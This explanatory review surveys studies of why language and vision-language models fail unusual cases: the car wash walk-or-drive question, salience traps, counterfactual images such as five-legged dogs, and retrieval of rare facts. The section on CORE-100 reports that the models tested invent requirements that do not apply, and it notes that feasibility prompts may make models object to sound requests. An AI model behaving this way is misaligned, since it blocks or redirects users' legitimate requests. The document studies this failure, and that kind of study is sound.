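IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes a common objection, that the question leaves out necessary information, such as where the car is. But if the car were already at the car wash, the user would need a second car to drive there, so the choice itself implies that the car is at hand. The models' explanations also rarely suggest that their answers rest on another reading of the question.

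Jo tested the objection more directly by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home and that her Honda Civic was in the driveway. The model still gave the wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It had been wrong every time without these facts, so ambiguity may explain some of the errors, but not most of them.

### How distance and purpose combine

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much the purpose of a trip affects the answer. They gave seven open-weight models three errands: washing a car 100 metres away, filling its tank 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre 80 metres away. Each errand was worded six ways, so every model had 18 prompts. The researchers compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the final answer, without letting the models write anything first.

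Six of the seven models preferred the right answer on only 9 of their combined 108 prompts. None of those nine was about the car wash, and six were about the flat tyre. The flat tyre case is debatable because Li and colleagues count driving as correct there, but elsewhere give driving on a flat tyre as an example of something infeasible. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, was right on 16 of its 18 prompts.

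The researchers then varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. At each distance $d$ they calculated

$$s(d) = \ln p(\text{walk}) - \ln p(\text{drive}),$$

which is positive when the model prefers walking. For coffee, the score should start high and fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, it should be negative at every distance if the model lets the purpose of the trip decide.

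In the six models that failed, the car wash score started positive and fell with distance, much as the coffee score did. The two curves were roughly related by

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ was between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model. The table shows four of the seven models.

| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Coffee: first distance favouring driving | Car wash: first distance favouring driving |
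|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B favoured walking over driving by odds of about 4,400 to 1 for a trip to the coffee shop and about 130 to 1 for a trip to the car wash. The purpose of the trip cut the odds by a factor of more than 30, but the short distance still outweighed it. The model treated the need to wash the car as one more reason to drive, when that need should have ruled out walking.

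The car wash curves start on the wrong side of zero. This matters more than the similarity in shape between the two curves, which Li and colleagues emphasize. The correlations are 0.80 to 0.97, but any two curves that fall with distance would tend to correlate, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.

GPT-OSS-120B's results are harder to interpret. Its car wash score was negative at every distance, which means it correctly favoured driving. Li and colleagues argue that it was right only because it had little preference for walking to begin with, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough. The score also became more negative with distance, but a model that fully understood the problem might also favour driving more strongly on longer trips. Wunderlich's results suggest that the model's success was fragile, since it was right in only one of ten attempts when asked to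 choose and give its reasoning at 50 metres.

A model that adds up considerations in this way can still be reliable if it gives the important one enough weight. When the wrong option was a cheaper business that didn't offer the service needed, five of six models chose correctly at every price difference tested.

### When the exception doesn't apply

A model could also get the car wash question right by always recommending driving. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for instance, can walk. They measured what they call selectivity,

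$$S = p_A - p_R,$$

where $p_A$ is how often a model chooses the action that the requirement calls for when the requirement applies, and $p_R$ is how often it chooses the same action after the edit. A model that always recommends driving scores 100% on ordinary tests of this kind but has a selectivity of zero.

Their final test, CORE-100, has 100 such pairs, which human raters checked. The last column below covers the 16 pairs in which, as in the car wash question, an object has to be at the destination.

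| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Object must be there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | not reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 28% |

All ten models the researchers tested applied nonexistent requirements more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 made only the first kind of error. The human figures somewhat overstate human accuracy, because the researchers kept only the pairs on which raters largely agreed, but the models were clearly too cautious. This caution complicates the idea that models simply follow the usual rule, since here they treat an ordinary case as an exception.

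The models missed hidden requirements most often in questions like the car wash one, where an object had to be present. On average, the ten models answered 73% of these questions correctly, compared with between 92% and nearly 100% for other hidden requirements, such as a shop being open. When the errand was to have a car fitted with new tyres across the street, they chose to drive only 46% of the time. An earlier, larger set of questions from the same researchers showed a similar gap, so the car wash question belongs to an especially difficult group of questions with hidden requirements.

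### Distracting numbers

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, attribute the error to how prominent the distance is. They define salience bias as a tendency to act on conspicuous but irrelevant details, especially numbers, and overlook what the task requires. Their test, SaliTrap, consists of 1,145 requests that can't be carried out, such as one for a plan to carry water with a slotted spoon. Each includes numbers that could prompt a calculation. To succeed, a model has to point out the problem instead of supplying a plan.

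The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did this 54.8% of the time, and eight models did it less than 30% of the time. These rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers rewrote the requests until a strong model failed and kept the successful traps. A more informative finding is that models did worse on requests with more numbers in all four categories of trap. The requests may have differed in other ways, such as length, so the extra numbers may not be the cause.

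Some models detected the problem but supplied a plan anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 did so in 86% of the cases in which it detected the problem, but they exclude cases in which it did and rightly refused. Including those cases lowers the figure to about 56%. The same calculation gives about 17% for Claude Opus 4.7.

The researchers retested these cases by asking four models only about the underlying fact, and the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had the knowledge but that the request suppressed it. This is convincing for the retested cases, but less surprising than it sounds, because the models had already mentioned the problem in their first answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the models had the knowledge in cases where their first answers mentioned no problem.

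### Prompts that work alone

If a model has the knowledge but doesn't use it, better instructions might help. Jo tried several additions to the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the most useful was STAR, a method for answering interview questions by describing the situation, task, action and result in that order.

| Added to the prompt | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 |
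| Role and facts about the user's car | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and facts about the car | 19 |
| All of these and further background | 20 |

STAR adds no information about cars. Jo attributes its success to the step in which the model writes down the task. In all 17 correct answers with the role and STAR alone, the model described the task mainly as getting the car to the car wash. In the three wrong answers, it described the task as getting the person there.

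The STAR instructions worked far less well in a realistic setting. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, repeated the test with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short STAR prompt, the model was right in all 100 trials. Jo then used the prompt from InterviewMate, an interview-coaching program. That prompt contains the same STAR instructions among more than 60 lines of other guidance. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

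Jo's explanation is that the longer prompt includes an instruction to lead with specifics, so the model commits to an answer before reasoning. In one reply from a separate trial, the model began by recommending walking, then worked out that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. But Jo's explanation can't be complete, because in the 20 trials with the first profile, Jo scored no reply as mentioning the requirement, either before or after the answer. The longer prompt also included instructions to play a job candidate and keep most answers to between 30 and 60 words, which Jo didn't test separately. Jo also didn't ask Sonnet 4.6 the question without STAR, so its perfect score may be partly due to the newer model.

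Prompts can also appear to help by making a model more cautious about everything. Wu and colleagues found that telling models to check whether a task is feasible greatly improved their scores on SaliTrap. But every request in SaliTrap has something wrong with it, so we can't tell from these scores whether the instruction also makes models object to requests that have nothing wrong with them.

Li and colleagues checked for this with their paired questions. They prompted four models to think step by step, to list the conditions for achieving the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and prompt clearly improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. A fourth prompt, to imagine that the most prominent thing or place in the question was unavailable, was much worse for DeepSeek-R1. It hardly changed the model's answers when the requirement applied, but raised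 its false alarm rate by 31 percentage points.

Stating the requirement itself was more effective. Adding a clause saying, for example, that a couch was too heavy to carry raised Llama 4 Scout's share of right answers from 80% to 97%. An irrelevant clause of similar length, about the couch's colour, made almost no difference. However, a user who thinks to mention the requirement probably doesn't need the model's advice.

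### Has the question been learned?

The original question has become too well known to be a good test. In Opper's later poll, *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, all six models chose to take the car. One model, Sonar Pro, cited the car wash test and named models that had passed it. The poll's wording may also have made the answer easier, because it asked whether to "take my car" instead of whether to drive. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, said that models no longer fail the question because it has been discussed on Reddit and they have learned it.

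Contamination can't explain all the right answers. Wunderlich published the first results four days after the Mastodon post, too soon for the discussion to have entered the tested models' training data. Five of those models, including Claude Opus 4.6, answered correctly ten times out of ten.

New questions of the same kind are a better test of what models have learned than the original question. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time on the 16 CORE-100 scenarios in which an object has to be present, so they seem to have learned something general. GPT-5.4 chose to take the car in Opper's poll but was right only 47% of the time on those scenarios. A single vote is weak evidence, but this pattern is consistent with a model that had learned the famous question without the principle behind it. These tests don't cover models released in autumn 2026, and a right answer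 to the original question would now reveal little about those models.

In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, an essay that predates the car wash question, Marcus and Davis argue that developers can fix any single failure but that new ones keep appearing. The July results support this more for some models than for others, since four of the ten got at least 96% of the scenarios of this kind right.

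### A frequent pattern or a prominent cue?

Tang attributes the car wash error to frequency. Walking is right in most situations that sound similar, so the model gives that answer even though one detail makes it wrong. Wu and colleagues attribute the error to the distance, which stands out and draws the model's attention away from the purpose of the trip.

*BrainBench* offers some evidence that frequency in training text matters. It tested eight models on 100 questions in 20 categories. Questions with an unstated physical requirement, such as whether to walk or sail to a dock to have a boat repaired, were among the hardest, with an average score of 40%. Questions about exponential growth were the easiest, at 95%. These are known for misleading people, but Tang suggests that models have seen many classic examples, such as the puzzle about lily pads that double in number every day. Models may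 therefore have little trouble with a counterintuitive answer if it is common in text. But each category has only five questions, and Tang didn't measure how often similar questions appear in training data.

Frequency also depends on which cases one counts. Most trips of 50 metres are on foot, but nearly all trips to a car wash are by car. Both patterns are common, so frequency alone doesn't explain why models follow the first one, though the prominence of the distance might.

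Prominence alone doesn't explain the mistake either. A prominent number leads the model to choose walking only if it has already learned that people usually walk short distances. Perhaps the most prominent cue determines which pattern the model applies, and the frequency of that pattern determines how strongly the model prefers the answer that follows from it. STAR's success fits this account because writing down the task makes the purpose of the trip more prominent without adding facts.

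The existing experiments can't separate the two influences. When Li and colleagues weakened the cue in 19 scenarios, for example by moving the car wash from 50 metres away to about two miles, average accuracy rose from 70% to 84%. But a longer distance is a less striking cue to walk, and people also choose to drive more often when the distance is longer.

A better experiment would vary frequency and prominence independently. Researchers could train models on text containing two invented rules, one much more common than the other, much as Huang and colleagues hid artificial tasks in ordinary text. They could then ask questions in which the rules conflict, making one rule's cue more conspicuous by repeating it or attaching a number to it. When the rare rule's cue is more conspicuous, models should still apply the common rule if frequency determines their answers, but the rare rule if prominence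 does.

An easier test would add irrelevant numbers to new versions of the car wash question, such as the price of a wash or the age of the car. These numbers give no reason to walk, so they should make little difference if the error comes from a frequent pattern about short trips. If models recommended walking more often with the numbers added, that would be evidence that conspicuous details distract them from the purpose of the trip.

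## Do vision systems report what is in the picture or what is usual?

In the car wash question, language models followed a familiar pattern even though the purpose of the trip made it wrong. Researchers can test this tendency more directly with pictures, by showing a model an unusual detail and checking whether its answer matches the picture or what is usual.

Early image classifiers had trouble with unusual scenes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained classifiers on photos from automatic wildlife cameras and found that they made many more errors at new locations. They illustrated the problem with a system that could recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. Later studies linked accuracy to how often a thing appears in web image collections. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues found that each tenfold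 increase in a concept's frequency brought roughly the same gain in accuracy. Parashar, Lin and colleagues found a similar link in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024).

More recent models have little trouble recognising familiar subjects. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five leading vision-language models ordinary pictures of animals, logos, flags and board games. All five models identified every subject and gave every count correctly, but they failed when the researchers altered the pictures.

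### Five legs on a dog

A counterfactual image is a picture altered to contradict what is usual, such as a dog with five legs. Vo and colleagues tested five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) on 1,392 pictures from seven domains, using neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The table gives averages for the five models.

| Domain | Typical alteration | Right answers | Usual but wrong answers |
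|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | one extra leg | 2% | 94% |
| Car and shoe logos | a fourth stripe on an Adidas shoe | 6% | 93% |
| National flags | a star or stripe added or removed | 9% | 89% |
| Chess pieces | one piece missing or replaced | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards | a row or column added or removed | 2% | 93% |
| Optical illusions | two circles that now really differ in size | 51% | 49% |
| Patterned grids | one cell that breaks the pattern | 22% | 43% |

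The last column gives a share of all answers, not only of errors. For the animals, about 96% of the errors gave the usual number of legs. Across the six counting domains, which exclude the illusions, about 90% of the errors gave the usual number.

The score for illusions is misleadingly high because half of those pictures were unaltered. The models were right on 78% of the original illusions and 24% of the altered ones. A model that always gave the well-known answer would score 50% overall.

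Vo and colleagues invented the patterns in the grids, so the models can't have memorized them, yet 56% of the wrong counts were the number that would fit the surrounding cells. A model can evidently pick up a default from most of a picture, rather than from training, and apply it to the one place where it doesn't hold.

Some of the errors may come from poor perception. The models got 18% of the shoe logos right but only 0.4% of the car logos, which take up much less of the picture. But tripling the width and height of the pictures raised average accuracy only from 15% to 18%. GPT-5, a newer model, scored 31% overall, with 85% on chess pieces but only 5% on animals.

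People easily count the legs of the altered animals if they have time to look, but with only a glimpse they, like vision systems, sometimes give the usual number. In a test with 78 participants, those who saw each picture for two seconds counted the legs correctly on 94% of the altered animals. Those who saw it for a fifth of a second were right only 50% of the time, and about a third of their answers gave the usual number.

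### Why the pictures come in pairs

When a model is shown an ordinary dog and correctly answers that it has four legs, it may have counted them or relied on dogs usually having four. A picture altered to show a dog with five legs separates these possibilities, but the model may also get it wrong because it failed to recognise the dog or understand the question. Researchers therefore compare the model's answers to two pictures that differ only in the detail they ask about.

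For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built 554 such pairs, including a giraffe with one head or five and a car with four wheels or six. They kept most counts small because models count less reliably as numbers rise. Each question had four possible answers, including the usual count and the one in the picture.

On average, 16 models were right on 91.6% of the ordinary pictures and 49.5% of the altered ones. They gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered pictures and some other wrong count for 11.4%, so about 77% of their errors on the altered pictures matched the usual answer. If the models simply counted badly, their errors should have been more spread out.

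A simple calculation shows what the pair adds. Suppose a model recalls the usual count in a share $r$ of cases and counts in the rest, with accuracy $c$. Its accuracy on each kind of picture is then

$$A_{\text{ordinary}} = r + (1-r)c, \qquad A_{\text{altered}} = (1-r)c .$$

The difference between the two is $r$. For the averages in *CounterCount*, $r$ is about 42% and $c$ about 85%. The ordinary pictures alone couldn't have revealed this, because a model that always counts, with 91.6% accuracy, scores the same on them as one that recalls the answer 80% of the time and otherwise counts with 58% accuracy. The calculation is a little too simple, since it predicts that models give the usual count for at least 42% of the altered pictures, slightly more than they did. Some altered pictures may also be harder to count.

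High accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor indicator of whether a model based its answers on what was in the picture. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered pictures right. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, got 64.6% of those right.

People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. These scores are based on majority votes among 25 people, so they don't show how often individuals were wrong. If each person were right 70% of the time, independently, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. The participants had also passed a screening test in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew to expect altered pictures. Even so, the gap between people and models is too large for these advantages to explain much of it. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some pictures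 were altered, the models' average score rose only to 53.8%.

In *CounterCount*, models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, giving the usual count for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed and 22% to 36% of those with parts added. The only change Vo and colleagues made to their animals was to add a leg, yet their models almost always missed it. The studies aren't directly comparable, since *CounterCount* tested newer models, covered many other body parts and objects, and often made larger changes.

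### Seen but not used

A vision-language model usually has an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers to produce an answer. If the answer gives the wrong number of legs, the encoder may have missed the extra leg, or the language model may have failed to use what the encoder detected.

Vo and colleagues tested where a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, goes wrong when it counts an animal's legs. A simple classifier trained on only the encoder's output distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals correctly 95% of the time. The complete model was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because it answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. A classifier that used the language model's last layer was still right 89% of the time, so the model seems to have kept the information almost until it produced its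 answer.

This is good evidence about one small model, but the researchers couldn't look inside the five leading models in the same way. The classifier may also have relied partly on traces of editing, if only the five-legged animals went through an editing step. In a test with plain rectangles, which avoids that problem, a classifier distinguished four from five 99% of the time, while the complete model did so 66% of the time. Rectangles have no usual number, so this model also counts poorly when it has no default answer.

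*CounterCount* measured attention, which controls how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. In the two models examined, the parts to be counted received 35% and 20% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Alzahrani and colleagues then increased attention to those parts in 14 open-weight models, which raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.3 percentage points, or about 18 of the 554 pictures. This small gain is probably an overestimate, because it uses the best of 12 settings for each model. The method also relied on people to mark the relevant parts.

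Letting models reason before answering had a similar effect, raising accuracy by an average of 3.8 points in the four models tested. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognise, raised the average for all 16 models by 4.3 points. All these changes shifted answers as would be expected if models detect more than they use in their answers, but most of the gap remained.

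Hiding the cues to a subject's identity had a larger effect in another experiment. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, identified the pieces of a model's image data that corresponded to the kind of animal, such as "peacock", and blocked the model from using them when it answered. On a mixture of ordinary and altered animals, this raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy at counting legs from 32% to 46% and Gemma-4-31B's from 41% to 59%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen pieces lowered both scores by about four points. The improvement from removing identity information suggests that this information had been misleading the models.

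Models can also do much better when they locate each item before counting. Vo and colleagues tested Molmo-72B, an open model trained to point at objects, and it got 49% of the altered animals right overall and 90% right when it pointed. The researchers didn't control when it pointed, so those cases may have been easier, but 90% is still far above the 2% average of the five leading models.

Giving models a closer view is less reliable. When o4-mini had tools for cropping and enlarging pictures, it used them on only 30% of the questions. When it used them on altered animals, it was right just 8% of the time. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) supplied the crops and enlargements themselves, so the models didn't have to decide whether to look more closely. This helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had little effect on several open models or made them worse.

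### When the picture overrides general knowledge

The opposite error also occurs. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured everyday objects, so that a strawberry might be blue. They then asked three models with about 7 billion parameters some questions about the pictured object and others about objects of that kind in general. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

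| Question | Ordinary picture | Recoloured picture |
|---|---|---|
| What color is this strawberry? | 85% | 83% |
| What color are most strawberries? | 85% | 43% |

The models described the blue strawberry almost as accurately as the red one. But when asked what color most strawberries are, models that could otherwise answer red often got it wrong when shown the blue picture. Questions about size produced the same pattern. When asked which of two things is generally larger, Qwen2-VL was right 97% of the time if the picture matched the correct answer and 23% of the time if it showed the sizes reversed. Some of these errors may occur because the models take the question to be about the picture, since people seldom attach a picture unrelated to their question.

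Golovanevsky and colleagues converted each layer's output into a provisional answer to see how the conflict developed inside the models. For the question about most strawberries, the usual colour often gained probability in the middle layers, and the colour in the picture overtook it near the end. In the model that Vo and colleagues examined, the usual answer ended up more probable, so the later layers don't always favour what is in the picture.

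The researchers could also change which answer a model gave. They measured the average difference between a model's internal state when the question said "this" and when it said "most", then added that difference while the model was answering. When models had wrongly given the usual colour, this switched 92.5% of their answers to the colour in the picture. Pushing the other way, towards general knowledge, worked in only about half of cases. The models clearly had both answers available, but the researchers calculated the adjustment from the same collection of pictures, so it might work less well on new ones.

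### This strawberry or most strawberries

The wording of a question determines whether the correct answer is what is in the picture or what is usual. Asked how many legs the dog in a picture has, a model that relies too much on general knowledge will answer "four" even if the picture shows five. Asked what colour most strawberries are, a model that relies too much on the picture will answer "blue" if the strawberries shown are blue. A model that mixes the two sources can make both mistakes, much as short distances and the purpose of a trip both influenced answers about the car wash.

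When asked about a picture, models get the colour of a strawberry right but the number of a dog's legs wrong, so the type of property seems to matter more here than the wording of the question. In tests by Wang and colleagues without examples in the prompt, Qwen3-VL-32B correctly named the colour of 70% of oddly coloured animals, but it correctly counted the legs of only 4% of animals with an unusual number of them. Colour covers most of an object, while counting requires a model to find each leg and track the total. Models may also get less practice at counting, because captions seldom say how many of something a picture shows. The recoloured objects in *Pixels Versus Priors* were also easier to see because they appeared on white backgrounds.

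Smaller wording changes had modest effects. When Vo and colleagues told models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from what was visible, accuracy rose by about two points. Asking models to check their answers raised it by about three. In *CounterCount*, replacing a specific name such as "parrot" with "animal" made almost no difference, so the picture alone is enough to trigger the usual answer.

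Stating the usual fact first makes the task somewhat harder. When Wang and colleagues began each question with a reminder such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs", Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy at counting legs fell from 33% to 29%. Sun and colleagues included such reminders in their main test, in which GPT-5 scored 78% on ordinary pictures and 47% on altered ones. These scores therefore aren't directly comparable with those from neutral questions.

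The two Molmo models, which can point to items in an image, pointed more often when asked to "count the legs" than when asked "how many legs". Their average accuracy across all seven domains was 45% with the first wording and 29% with the second. For the five leading models, the difference was only about one percentage point. An instruction to count seems to help mainly when it causes a model to use a different method.

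### Examples in the prompt

Putting solved examples before the question can also change a model's answers. Vo and colleagues showed models one normal animal and one with an extra leg, each labeled with the correct number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy on altered animals rose from 10% to 25%, but o4-mini's rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%, and some of its responses suggested the labels might be wrong.

The researchers then described the labels as verified and added a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1 reached 61% accuracy. With the same help, o4-mini gave the usual number in 13% of its answers, down from 97%, but only 8% of its answers were right. Most of the rest were other wrong counts. A model that stops giving the usual number will therefore still answer wrongly if it can't count the legs.

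Wang and colleagues argue that such tests used too few examples with too little variety. They gave models up to 32 examples of the same task as the question. They balanced these examples across the possible answers and, where they could, between ordinary and altered pictures. Their five tasks covered leg counts, animal colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction an object faces, and the position of one object relative to another.

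With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B, improved by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only shown the models how to format their answers, accuracy should have risen on both kinds, although ordinary pictures left less room for improvement. Models of similar size from four other families or versions also improved on the two kinds combined. The researchers didn't test o4-mini this way, so it isn't clear whether more examples would have helped.

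The examples could have worked by making models examine the picture more carefully, or by making unusual answers seem more likely. Suppose a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that a dog has four legs, and the visual evidence is 20 times as probable if the dog has five legs as if it has four. By Bayes' rule, the odds still favour four legs by about 50 to 1. If half the examples show unusual animals, the model might reasonably start from even odds instead, and the same evidence would favour five legs by 20 to 1. Favouring four legs is reasonable in everyday use, where an apparent fifth leg is far more likely to be a tail or part of another dog.

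Changed expectations can't explain the whole improvement. Sixteen examples of counting animals' legs raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on a mixture of ordinary and altered animals from 32% to 54%. Sixteen examples of counting plain shapes raised it to 44%, about half as large a gain, although nothing in them suggested that animals might have unusual numbers of legs. Examples with blank images lowered accuracy to 28%, so a longer prompt alone doesn't help.

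The examples also made leg counts on ordinary animals less accurate, by about 7 points in the 32-billion-parameter model and 6 in the largest one. This would be expected if the examples make models too ready to report something unusual.

Examples help less when the model lacks the underlying skill. They brought smaller gains for altered animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. When Wang and colleagues asked models to count between 8 and 16 plain shapes, examples improved accuracy at some numbers and lowered it at others, such as 10 and 15. Plain shapes have no usual number, so the difficulty was in the counting itself.

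### Drawing what is unusual

Making the altered pictures also tested how well image generators handle rare cases. Wang and colleagues had Google's Gemini models edit pictures to show something unusual. Two people then checked the results without being told what each picture was meant to show, and accepted only 510 of 936.

| Alteration | Usable pictures | Attempts | Share usable |
|---|---|---|---|
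| Number of legs | 110 | 302 | 36% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 80 | 208 | 38% |
| Direction an object faces | 80 | 158 | 51% |
| Colour of an animal | 120 | 135 | 89% |
| Shape of a traffic sign | 120 | 133 | 90% |

A preference for the familiar could explain some of the failures. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. But the rejection rates are only partial evidence of this preference, because the checkers also rejected pictures for blur, hidden legs, visible editing marks and any disagreement about the answer. The published figures don't separate these rejections from rejections of pictures that showed the usual thing.

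The differences between tasks suggest that the difficulty of the change also matters. The generator successfully produced nearly all the pink tigers and diamond-shaped stop signs, although these are as unusual as a five-legged dog. Changing a colour leaves the rest of the picture as it was, but an extra leg has to join the body in a plausible place and fit the way the animal stands.

A fairer test would compare equally difficult edits to things with and without a usual form, such as adding a leg to a dog and to an invented creature with no standard number of legs. If the generator failed more often with the dog, mostly by leaving it with four legs, that would be much stronger evidence that it tends to produce what is familiar.

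## What helps models get rare cases right, and at what cost?

Few photographs of pink tigers exist, yet Gemini's image models drew nearly all the pink tigers that Wang and colleagues asked for. The models presumably combined what they had learned about pink things and about tigers. Cases like this are the best objection to the statistical argument. A model may be able to combine common parts to produce a case that is absent from its data, and when it can, the missing mass overstates how often it will fail.

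### A phrase that never appeared in training

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but "a beautiful five days" is also correct. The second phrase is unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested whether a model can learn this construction without seeing it. They trained small language models on a collection of about 100 million words, which is as much as a person could plausibly encounter. They found the construction 2,448 times, in about 0.02% of the sentences, and then trained new models on the same collection without those sentences.

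A model passed a test item if it scored the correct phrase above four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a beautiful days". Guessing would pass 6.25% of the items. Models trained on the full collection passed 70%, and models that had never seen the construction passed 47%. If the four comparisons were independent, these figures would correspond to about 91% and 83% accuracy on each comparison.

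The researchers also replaced all 2,448 instances with a word order that English doesn't allow, such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on that text passed only 37% of the test for that order. They therefore did worse on an invented order they had seen thousands of times than on a real one they had never seen. The search may have missed a few instances of the real construction, but that probably doesn't explain the 47%, because adding 300 stray examples of an invented order made almost no difference to the results.

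The models seem to have learned the unseen construction from other phrases. When Misra and Mahowald also removed phrases that treat an amount as a single thing, such as "a few days is all we need", the construction became 36.5% less likely on average. Removing a much larger amount of random text had a smaller effect. Surprisingly, removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look most similar to the construction, had almost no effect.

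These tests cover word order, but something similar happens with the meanings of single words. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) compared models of about the same size trained on 10 million or 100 million words. When a word occurred equally often in both collections, the models trained on more text understood it better on average. The additional text must have helped in some way other than repeating the word.

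### Combining things seen once

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* proves that a model can combine rare features even if each appeared only once in training. The proof assumes that every example contains a few features and that the right answer is the sum of their values plus random noise. Suppose a model has already learned the values of the common features. If an example with one rare feature has a total of 13, and its common features account for 10, the rare feature is worth about 3. If another example shows that a second rare feature is worth about 4, the model can predict that the two together will add about 7.

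Each of these estimates includes the noise from its single example. If that noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and a new case has $t$ such features, the expected squared error is roughly $\sigma^2 t$, ignoring logarithmic factors and a small error from everything else. Learning the features separately can save a lot of data. A thousand rare features form almost 500,000 pairs, but a model that does this could handle any pair after about 1,000 examples.

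The paper also tests this with small image networks that had to add the values of three handwritten characters. Ten of the characters appeared in only one training example each, and the test put two of those ten together.

| Network | Test loss with memorization | Test loss without memorization |
|---|---|---|
| Processes each picture separately, then adds | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Processes each picture separately, then combines with a small network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
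| Mixes the three pictures from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The last column gives results for networks trained with strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small and here stopped the networks from memorizing. The results support Feldman's claim that memorizing singletons is useful, and extend it to cases that resemble no single training example. But the successful networks had a structure that suited the task, and the test reused the same ten drawings, so the experiment is weak evidence about large language models, which have to learn what the parts are.

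Adding the parts together is also the wrong way to handle exceptions. Most of Li and colleagues' models did roughly that with the car wash question and chose to walk, so a model can have all the parts it needs and still combine them wrongly.

Learning from common parts is most promising for unusual events, such as a scooter falling into the road. It helps with exceptions if the model has also learned which consideration takes priority. It does almost nothing for arbitrary facts such as Virginia Raggi's dates of office, which no combination of common facts can produce.

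### Looking facts up

Retrieval is a more direct remedy for arbitrary facts. A program searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, so the model can draw the answer from them instead of from its training. Kandpal and colleagues found that this makes accuracy depend less on how often a fact appeared in the training data. However, the search can also miss rare subjects.

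An older search method, BM25, matches words and gives rare ones more weight, roughly $\ln(N/n)$ for a word that occurs in $n$ of $N$ passages. With a million passages, a name in 10 of them gets a weight of about 11.5, while a word in half of them gets about 0.7. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to convert the question and the passages into lists of numbers, then picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. It can match "wife" with "married", but the network has to learn how to represent each name, and rare names appear in few training examples.

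*RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on PopQA. The table shows the share of questions whose answer appeared in the first ten passages.

| Search method | Rare subjects | Fairly rare subjects | Common subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Contriever (dense) | 52.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed (larger, dense) | 55.0% | 63.5% | 89.9% |
| Contriever after RPDR training | 74.5% | 76.8% | 81.3% |

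BM25 did better on rare subjects than on common ones, probably because a rare name matches only a few pages. The dense methods did better on common subjects. RPDR, the researchers' own method, trains Contriever further on generated questions about little-known subjects. When GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, RPDR raised accuracy by 11.7 points over the original Contriever.

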